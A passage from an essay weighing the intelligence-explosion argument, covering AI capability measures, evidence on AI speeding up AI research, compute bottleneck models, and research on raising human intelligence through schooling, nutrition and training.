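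By May 2026 the best horizon had reached 16 hours, the length of the longest tasks. METR says the test can't measure beyond that, so there is no dependable figure for the newest models. Abilities that could speed up AI research were also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026).

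Longer tasks would help, but Lee points out that some work doesn't fit the format at all. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check. In a workplace, people may have to find out what needs doing, consult others, and change their goals halfway through. They may also disagree about whether the job was done well.

Of the common measures, the time horizon is still the closest to the capacity that Chalmers called G, since METR chose the tasks to reflect the skills of software engineers and researchers. But strict tracking would also require a model with twice the horizon to be able to create models with at least twice the horizon of those its predecessor could create, and METR's results don't show whether this is the case.

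### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids the limits of a single test by combining many. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one general level of capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and its own curve. As a model's capability rises past a benchmark's difficulty, the model's expected score climbs along that curve from near 0% to near 100%. Epoch AI then computes the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Old and new models can share a scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect the tests they did take.

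The method comes from psychology, where it is called item response theory. It works much like Elo, with the questions as opponents. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, recommends it over the usual averaging of a model's scores. An average treats easy and hard questions as interchangeable, so it only ranks the models. Federiakin argues that item response theory gives an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability.

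But the equal intervals depend on the assumed shape of the curves. Stretching the upper half of the scale and redrawing every curve to match would give exactly the same predicted scores. Epoch AI says a gain of 10 points should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on its scale. The scale also has no true zero. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, so these scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

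The index and the time horizon are an actual case of Ord's problem. When the index was launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would correspond to four doublings, or a horizon 16 times as long. Steady progress on the index is therefore exponential progress on the time horizon. The two measures can also give different impressions of a particular model. In spring 2026 Claude Mythos's result on METR's tasks alarmed people, but Marcus noted that the model was not far from the existing trend on the index. That may be because the index covers more than software.

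Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the index in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Epoch AI also warns that developers can make their models look more capable than they are by training them for particular benchmarks. It adds that a highly specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its field.

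### A percentage score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten broad abilities based on a successor of Carroll's hierarchy, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory, and each is worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, a weakness that an average over ordinary benchmarks would have hidden.

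The equal weights are a choice, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies to them. Nobody can show that hearing should count for as much as reasoning, or that the rise from 27% to almost 60% means that GPT-5 was twice as intelligent as GPT-4. The test also leaves out physical skills. And because the scale ends at 100%, a machine that surpassed every living mathematician would get the same 10% for mathematics as one that only matched a well-educated adult. The score can measure progress towards the human level, but not an intelligence explosion beyond it.

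## Whether more intelligence speeds up technology

The singularity argument requires a scale of intelligence, but it also requires that minds higher on the scale invent more and that their inventions speed up technology as a whole. The longest record of whether this happens comes from people.

### Test scores and patents

The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. His team gave the SAT to bright 12- and 13-year-olds, several years before most Americans take it, and the study has followed thousands of them since. In 2014, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported that 1,650 participants from the top 1% in mathematical reasoning had a combined total of 681 patents and 7,572 refereed articles by about age 50.

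Differences within the top 1% mattered too. Participants in the top quarter of this group had roughly three times the odds of holding a patent as those in the bottom quarter, and roughly five times the odds of having a scientific publication. This counts against the popular idea that extra intelligence makes no difference beyond an IQ of about 120.

But parents who enter a 12-year-old for the SAT are unusual, and high scores helped many of the children get into faster courses and better universities. In 2008 Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow compared participants who had similar degrees from similar universities. Those with higher early maths scores still had more patents and scientific publications, so credentials can't fully explain the difference. Ambition or an early love of mathematics might explain part of it.

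*The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), by the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues, avoids the problem of unusual parents by using data from Finland, which conscripts most of its young men and tests their reasoning. It linked the test results of about 350,000 men to patents and family income. Men with higher IQs were more likely to become inventors, and IQ mattered more for inventing than for becoming a doctor or a lawyer. IQ also explained more of the differences in who became an inventor than parents' income or education did, though most men with high IQs never patent anything.

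The link between IQ and inventing remained when Aghion's team compared brothers close in age, who share most of their upbringing, though brothers can still differ in health, personality and luck with teachers. A high IQ raised a boy's chance of inventing by more if his father was richer, which suggests that some able boys from poorer families never got the opportunity.

Even if the whole relationship is causal, it describes who invents things, not how fast technology advances. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. A slightly less able Bell might have lost the patent, but the world would still have had the telephone. When several people are close to the same invention, the winner can gain far more from being first than everyone else does.

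### Why research takes more effort than it used to

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues measured how much progress a given amount of research produces at the level of whole industries. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, then divided the rate of progress by that number to get research productivity.

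The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity, the growth rate divided by research effort, fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, although IQ scores rose for much of the period.

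Thorstad gives similar examples from other fields. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easy fish are caught first and even a better angler is left with the difficult ones.

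One cause of the decline is that human researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. This might affect AI less, because an AI can hold far more of a field's knowledge. Thorstad accepts this but argues that the rest of the difficulty comes from the problems themselves.

Still, the figures for Moore's law are compatible with an intelligence explosion. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in 43 years while research effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, and their number had doubled with each doubling of computing power, the supply of research would have risen by 100% each time and the need for it by about 14%. Even with a lot of duplicated work, each doubling would have come sooner than the last.

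No such programs existed, and thinking alone could not have built the chip factories. But the calculation shows that ideas getting harder to find does not by itself determine whether more intelligence speeds up technology. As in the research-labour model, the outcome depends on whether the difficulty of research or the supply of it grows faster.

The decline also depends on counting progress in percentages. Doubling the 3,500 transistors of a 1972 chip added 3,500, while doubling the 114 billion of a 2022 chip would add 114 billion. If we count transistors added, researchers have become far more productive. Economists have good reason to use percentages, since living standards have not risen in proportion to the number of transistors. For the singularity argument, the right unit depends on how much a better chip helps researchers design the next one.

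### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's objections from bottlenecks and physics are harder to answer with a calculation about research effort. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps took no time, the algorithm would run only ten times faster, because the last tenth would take as long as before. Better hardware also requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. Thorstad finds it implausible that all these processes could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

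Chips are already running into physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes the heat harder to remove. Thorstad concludes that any route to better AI will eventually meet such limits, and that growth will slow while engineers look for ways around them.

These arguments work best against the claim that growth continues forever, which few defenders of an intelligence explosion make. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in infinite growth. A model of runaway growth can be right about a large part of the curve and wrong about the end of it. Thorstad himself allows that falling research productivity may not much hinder progress a short way beyond present knowledge. The dispute is about how far AI can get before the limits take effect, and little can be inferred about the limits on software from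 the width of an atom.

He also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, so anyone who predicts sustained runaway growth bears the burden of proof. This is a fair objection to predictions of growth by many orders of magnitude, but it is less persuasive against predictions of a tenfold speed-up lasting a few years, which would still change the world a great deal.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

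Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, posed a more precise version of the question in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks what the marginal returns to intelligence are in each kind of work, and what else the work needs. In economics, the marginal return to something is the extra output that one more unit of it brings. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots are of little use if it has run out of planes.

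He lists five things that can limit the returns:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells take time to divide and animals take time to grow, and many experiments can't start until others finish.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but few new measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, tiny errors grow so fast that even a superb forecaster can't see very far ahead.
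- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and clinical trials slow down technologies that already work.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Some of these limits weaken with time, because intelligence helps researchers find ways around them. For example, a biologist can develop a test that uses cells in a dish instead of waiting for slow experiments on mice. Other limits, such as the speed of light, are absolute. Amodei therefore expects the returns to intelligence to be modest at first and much greater later. He rejects both the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world in seconds and the idea that it would hardly matter.

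His main forecast is that millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argues that a few discoveries, often made by small groups of clever people, drive much of the field. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of an immune system in bacteria, but took about 25 years to realise that it could edit genes, a delay that slow experiments do not explain.

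Amodei argues that clinical trials, an obvious obstacle to faster progress, are slow partly because most drugs barely work. More effective drugs do need smaller trials, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. A drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients. But a stronger effect does not speed up the detection of harm that takes years to appear, or the testing of a treatment for ageing, where patients have to age before anyone knows the result.

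Some experts who commented in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) see similar limits. One said that AI cannot hurry peer reviewers or co-authors who don't answer. Another described a project that had spent 12 months of experiments optimising the wrong thing. This researcher was unsure whether an AI of human ability would have noticed, and feared that a robotic laboratory running day and night could waste money faster than people do. Speed alone would not have prevented the mistake, though greater intelligence might have.

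The tenfold figure is Amodei's judgement, not a measurement, and he runs a company that sells AI. But his list of limits makes the disagreement testable, because each limit slows some fields more than others.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

Almost none of them apply to mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and nobody had been able to prove it since it was proposed in 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

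The proof was 17 million lines long, too much for any person to read, but it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks, which its members describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed by computer both this proof and a later version of only 76,000 lines, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

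The result is strong evidence that greater ability can speed up discovery in fields where thinking is the only bottleneck, but it does not show how common such fields are. Mathematicians need no cells, patients or particle accelerators, and an AI can practise on millions of problems because a program can check each proof immediately. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first, and that other sciences will follow only as far as they can remove the bottlenecks in checking their own results. A theorem is also not itself a technology, and this one did not suddenly give engineers new machines, because many mathematicians had already proved results that assumed the hypothesis was true.

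In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues report a survey of 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 45-hour week, that would leave about 18% more time for everything else. The scientists spent most of the saved time on more research. But about 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing ideas and checking the AI's output.

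The hours are the scientists' own estimates, and many of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI. The backlog is harder to explain by optimism about AI. It means that many laboratories are producing ideas faster than they can test them, so more ideas would help little unless they were better. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, quotes Codreanu as saying that discovery is still limited by tasks "that AI may not yet be very good at".

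The way scientists use AI is consistent with this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field, usually because it would help them finish tasks faster. Liao, Shan and Chatterji warn, however, that gains in some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks don't speed up.

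Finding a candidate can be a very small part of a discovery. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an AI that took two days to reach a hypothesis that had taken a laboratory most of a decade, which shows how much time a good hypothesis might save. In 2023 the company also announced 2.2 million new crystal structures. Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* reports that materials scientists who examined them found "mostly junk". AI had greatly increased the number of candidates without a similar increase in usable materials.

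Science also may not progress faster just because each scientist produces more. *AI alati ubrzavaju znanstvene karijere, ali sužavaju teme istraživanja*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, reports that researchers at the University of Chicago and Tsinghua University analysed 41 million papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI tools published about three times as many papers as others and collected nearly five times as many citations. But papers that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, which would explain some of the threefold difference. The narrowing is small, but when many people work on the same problems, they often get the same results, as Bell and Gray did.

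### What companies have measured about AI research

AI research is the field that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Much of it consists of writing and running programs, so an AI can test many of its ideas without a laboratory.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of AI's share of this work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The estimate used a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

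Anthropic's own models produced the estimate by rating internal messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic admits other companies have no standard method for producing a comparable number, and that using AI to judge the work of AI is risky. The figure also describes who does the work and doesn't directly measure how much faster it goes. If the 26% had taken people no time and nothing else had changed, the same staff could have done about 35% more work.

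METR tried to measure the speed of AI progress directly. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

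The explanation for the rise in the measured scores is partly a judgement. METR was confident that training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not begun to grow faster. It estimated that the use of AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On that estimate, progress without the extra help from AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

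The 1.9 figure could be too high for several reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, the kind that also favoured AI in mathematics, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The comparison also assumes that the index has equal intervals. METR thinks the figure could instead understate what is coming, because researchers are still automating more of their work.

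Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is helping.

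Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and an earlier trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), gave it good reason to. Experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks and could use AI tools on only some of them. They expected the tools to make them faster, but took 19% longer on the tasks where the tools were allowed. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that the tools would cut the time by nearly 40%.

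Today's tools are much better, so the 19% figure is out of date. The gap between people's impressions and the measured times is still relevant to any survey about AI and productivity.

Individuals could also really gain twelvefold while the company gains much less. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half deciding what to try, and each experiment needs equal time for both. If the code took no time, the researcher could run only twice as many experiments. Thomas Kwa of METR used this kind of reasoning to model how a large rise in Anthropic's code output affects its research. When code becomes easy to produce, people also write it for ideas they would not have thought worth testing before, so research speeds up by less than the volume of code suggests. Others at METR disagree with the model.

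The ability to decide what to try is therefore the one to track. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Matching a good researcher falls short of surpassing one, but it is closer to what the singularity argument requires than writing more code is.

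A doubling of speed is a large effect, and it is the first good evidence that AI is accelerating AI research at a leading company. It is not yet an explosion, which would require the speed to keep rising. Some commentators expect one soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures in which the company's research is nearly fully automated by the end of 2027. The rise from under 1% to 26% was fast, but half a year of data is little to extrapolate from, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

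### What models predict if compute is scarce

In models of whether the acceleration can sustain itself, one crucial number is the return to software research, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort doubles. In the research-labour model this return equals λ/β, so once AI does all the research, runaway growth requires a return above 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, estimated the return at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

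That range includes both progress that keeps accelerating and progress that slows down. The estimates rely on past improvements in algorithms, made while the number of researchers and the supply of computing power were both growing, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress each caused. The estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, only compute limits the pace. That limit could be severe, because AI researchers learn what works by training models, and a million automated researchers would still have to share the same chips. The extra researchers would help only to the extent that reasoning can replace experiments.

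Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. A common formula for the rate of progress, with compute *C* and research labour *L* counting equally, is

progress = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity. If compute stays at 1 and labour grows, the formula gives these results:

| Research labour | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
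|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress if labour replaces compute easily (σ = 2) | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |
| Progress if it replaces compute poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |

In the second case, no number of researchers can do more than double the rate of progress.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from data on research compute, staff and wages at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the companies used much more compute per researcher when it became cheaper relative to staff, the two are good substitutes. In their basic model σ was about 2.6, which implies that scarce compute would not stop an explosion.

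They then allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to be about as large as the best current models. Those models kept growing, so a given amount of compute could run fewer and fewer such experiments. The estimate of σ then fell to about zero, which means that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra compute. Both estimates use the same data, so choosing between them depends on how large an experiment must be to teach researchers something about the largest models.

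The data also cover only four companies over ten years, so neither estimate deserves much confidence. Researchers learn a great deal from small models, but some methods that work on a small model fail on a large one. The answer may vary by kind of research.

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or compute, including compute for experiments, would seriously hold Anthropic back in the following 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The finding also concerns a company that keeps adding compute, whereas Whitfill and Wu ask what would happen if AI labour grew much faster than compute.

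If experiments become the scarce resource, the quality of researchers matters more than their number. A thousand more researchers of the same ability would mostly be waiting for chips, whereas a better researcher could see in advance that an experiment was not worth running, or get the same answer from a smaller model. Standard models of research labour omit this effect, although it is the clearest way that greater intelligence, rather than more work, could keep the loop going.

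## What schooling, training, drugs and brain stimulation do to intelligence

Vinge and Chalmers both thought that people, not just machines, might raise their own intelligence and then use it to find further improvements. Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a healthy person's mental abilities. Treating an illness or correcting a poor diet can also raise mental abilities, but only up to the normal range.

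### How transfer separates ability from practice

Someone's score on an intelligence test can rise because they have seen similar questions before, improved at one skill, or become better at thinking in general. To tell these apart, psychologists look for transfer, which is improvement on tasks the person has not practised.

In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase described a student, Steve Faloon, who practised repeating strings of digits for about 230 hours over 20 months. At first he could repeat seven digits, like most people, and by the end he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner, and he remembered many of the digits by grouping them into running times. He could still repeat only about six letters. Many IQ tests include a digit task, so the practice would have raised his IQ score without making him any better at remembering other things.

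A rise in *g* should raise scores on different tests in proportion to their *g* loadings. If *g* rose by 10 points, scores should rise by about 8 points on a test with a loading of 0.8 and by about 4 on a test with a loading of 0.4. If a person's score rises by 10 points on one test and doesn't change on the others, they have probably learned something specific to that test.

### Haier's argument that nobody has raised intelligence

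In 2014 Haier argued that nobody had shown that brain training, early childhood education or any other intervention raises general intelligence. Part of his argument is that test scores, unlike weight, have no ratio scale, so a change in them is ambiguous. In his example, a student takes the SAT while ill and scores higher after recovering. The second score may only be a better estimate of an ability that never changed.

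Haier also points out that people chosen for their low scores will usually do better on a retest without any help, because some of them were unlucky the first time. He asks what training would have accomplished if everyone in a study received it and their ranking stayed the same.

Everyone's intelligence could rise without changing their rank order, just as people who all grew five centimetres would be taller but in the same order. Researchers don't need a ratio scale to show an increase either. A Celsius thermometer can show that a room has become warmer, even though the scale has no true zero. Researchers do need a test that measures the same thing both times, and a control group to allow for luck and practice. Haier himself accepts that large randomised studies avoid many of the problems if they test people only after the intervention, and he considers methods that estimate an ability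 from several tests promising. His more serious objection is that a higher score may reflect a narrow skill, and even a perfect scale for each test would not show whether it does.

Others think that general ability has already risen. *Inequality, Education, Workforce Preparedness, and Complex Problem Solving* calls it a myth that this ability cannot change, citing mainly the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century and the effect of schooling.

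### The Flynn effect

The rise in scores from one generation to the next is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Researchers measure it by giving the same test to people born in different years, or by giving the same people an old test and a new one. Test makers reset the average to 100 with each new edition, so if scores have risen, people will score lower on the new edition than on the old one.

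*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, tested between 1957 and 1999. Scores rose by about three points per decade of birth, close to the usual estimate for the twentieth century. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) reports average gains of three to four points a decade for reasoning about unfamiliar problems and two points for knowledge such as vocabulary.

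At three IQ points a decade, scores rise 30 points in a century, so an average person from a hundred years ago would score about 70 on today's scale, near the usual cutoff for intellectual disability. Hardly anyone believes that half of our great-grandparents were intellectually disabled, so at least part of the gain can't be a rise in everything people mean by intelligence.

The rise has also slowed or reversed in some places. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites one review that found falling scores in seven European countries and another analysis that found them in 13 countries on several continents. In Norway, scores rose until about 1993 and then fell. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) found both the rise and the fall when comparing brothers born in different years. Brothers have the same parents, so changes in which families have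 more children cannot explain either trend.

*Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) compared the results of 186 people who took both the old and new editions of the leading adult IQ test, and found a gain in the United States of only 1.2 points a decade. The rate can matter a great deal in death penalty cases, because American courts do not allow the execution of people with an intellectual disability, and the standard correction for an outdated test subtracts 0.3 points for every year since its makers set the average. For a test that is 16 years out of date, the standard correction is about five points, but the new rate would reduce it to about two. The sample was small, though, and included no children. Another American study, described in ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber*, found that overall scores fell over 13 years, most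 steeply among people aged 18 to 22.

### Whether g rose

In most studies, the gains do not follow the pattern that a rise in *g* would produce. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) analysed results from the same three tests that Norway has given its conscripts since 1954. The rise came mainly from puzzles made of geometric figures, and the later fall mainly from the word and arithmetic tests. The paper attributes neither trend to *g*. Changes in the world can also make an old test harder. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites a suggestion that Norwegians now rely on digital tools for calculation and that the vocabulary test contains outdated words.

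Giangrande and colleagues also found that gains on most subtests were out of proportion to their *g*-loadings, with scores rising more than expected on visual tasks and less on verbal ones. But they reject calling the gains "hollow". They argue that *g* is a statistical construct and not intelligence itself, and that nobody dismisses the harm from iodine deficiency or a brain injury because it doesn't match the *g*-loadings. This is a good reply to anyone who calls the gains worthless, but it doesn't show that people became more able in general.

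One proposed explanation is that people have specialised. Oberleiter and colleagues compare this with a decathlete who concentrates on one event. The athlete's total score rises at first, but performance in that event becomes a worse guide to performance in the others. If people have specialised in the same way, correlations between tests should have weakened. Some Austrian data show this. But Oberleiter and colleagues found no such change among 204 Austrian military pilots and air traffic controllers, although most of their scores rose. The group was small and highly selected, so this is weak evidence against specialisation in the general population.

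The dispute affects Hanson's argument that rising scores would help take people to superintelligence anyway. In reply, Chalmers allowed for a gain of 90 points in 300 years, enough for AI+ but not for AI++. That figure now looks too high, because 1.2 points a decade would add only 36 points in 300 years, and in countries where scores are falling there is no gain to extrapolate. A 90-point gain would raise the average to 190 on today's scale, a score that normally only about one person in a billion would reach. But if most of the gain came from familiarity with puzzles, a population with that average would not be as intelligent as people who score 190 today.

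### What a year of school adds

Children with higher IQ scores tend to stay in school longer, so a correlation between schooling and IQ does not show that schooling raises IQ. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets, covering 615,812 people, from studies designed to separate the effect of schooling from this selection.

| What the studies compare | People | IQ points per extra year of education |
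|---|---|---|
| People with similar early test scores who stayed in education for different lengths of time | 51,645 | 1.2 |
| People affected and unaffected by laws that lengthened compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 2.1 |
| Children on either side of the birthday cutoff for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 |

PsyPost's *Formal schooling boosts executive functions beyond natural maturation* gives an example of the birthday method. If the cutoff is 1 September, a child born on 31 August starts school a year earlier than one born on 2 September, although they are almost the same age. This method gives the largest estimate partly because many of its tests covered school subjects. The effect was 6.2 points on tests of those subjects, such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 on the others. The children were only about ten on average, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies of this kind that followed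 children into adulthood.

Changes in the law provide better evidence of a lasting effect. In the 1960s Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, with districts making the change at different times. By comparing young men from districts that had and had not yet made the change, researchers estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per year of school. Across all the studies of such laws, the effect did not shrink with age, even in people tested at around 70. But these laws mainly affect teenagers who would otherwise have left school, so the two-point average may not apply to someone deciding whether to do a PhD.

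Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains from successive years of education add up. Twelve years at two points each would come to 24 points, but they suspect that later years bring less. They call education the most consistent and durable method yet found for raising intelligence, by which they mean scores on cognitive tests. Most of the studies could not show whether *g* had risen.

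Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, used data on 1,091 people from around Edinburgh, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11. All of them took ten tests at about 70. They compared three models of how education affected the later scores after allowing for the early one. Education worked only through *g* in the first model, through *g* and also directly on particular tests in the second, and only directly on particular tests in the third. The third model fitted best. It linked education to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering a story, but not to the three tests of holding digits, letters or positions in mind.

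*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that the meaning of this result depends on what *g* is. If *g* is a single cause, education seems not to affect it. If *g* emerges because narrow abilities help each other grow, as in mutualism, education could never act on *g* directly, so a model should not be expected to show that it does. But mutualism also predicts that gains in one ability will spread to others. Education was not linked to three of the tests, even though almost 60 years passed between the two rounds of testing, which suggests that the spread is limited.

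Schooling is therefore the best-supported way to raise the scores of healthy people, but each year adds only a few points, and people have a limited number of years for it.

### Iodine and other remedies for a deficit

The largest gains come from preventing damage. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, and a severe shortage during pregnancy can permanently harm the child's brain. In 2005 Ming Qian and colleagues combined 37 Chinese studies and found that children in areas with severe iodine deficiency scored about 12 IQ points lower than children elsewhere. Other effects of poverty could explain part of that gap, but trials support a causal effect of iodine. In a trial published by Michael Zimmermann and colleagues in 2006, 310 iodine-deficient schoolchildren in Albania received either iodised oil or a placebo. Six months later, the treated children did better on four of seven tests,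 including one of abstract reasoning.

The benefit seems to disappear when the iodine deficiency is mild. In a trial published in 2017, 832 pregnant women in India and Thailand with at most a mild deficiency took iodine or a placebo every day. At five or six years old, the children whose mothers had taken iodine scored no higher than the others.

Without treatment, the inherited disorder phenylketonuria usually causes severe intellectual disability, but a special diet from soon after birth allows most children with it to develop normally. The same diet would not raise the intelligence of a child without the disorder.

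Preventing a deficit can raise a whole country's average score, and better nutrition and health care are among the usual explanations of the Flynn effect. But each deficit can be removed only once, which Oberleiter and colleagues mention as a possible reason why scores stopped rising early in rich countries such as Denmark and Finland.

### Working-memory training

Working memory is the ability to keep information in mind while using it. People with more of it tend to reason better, so training it might raise general ability. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues had adults practise a game in which a square moves around a screen while a voice reads out letters. The player has to notice when the position or the letter matches the one from a certain number of steps earlier. After 8 to 19 days of training, players improved more on a reasoning test than people who had not trained, and those who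 trained longer gained more.

The control group in Jaeggi's study had no training, so the players may have tried harder because they expected to improve. In 2013 Thomas Redick and colleagues gave one group 20 sessions of the memory game and another group 20 sessions of a different task. Both groups got better at what they practised, but the memory game brought no gains on 17 ability tests. Haier cites this study as one of several that failed to reproduce Jaeggi's result.

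Reviews disagreed at first. In 2015 Jacky Au and colleagues combined 20 studies and found an average gain in reasoning equivalent to three or four IQ points. The next year Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications and found no convincing gain in reasoning when the comparison group also practised something. This comparison is fairer, and it suggests that training improves the practised task and very similar ones, but not intelligence.

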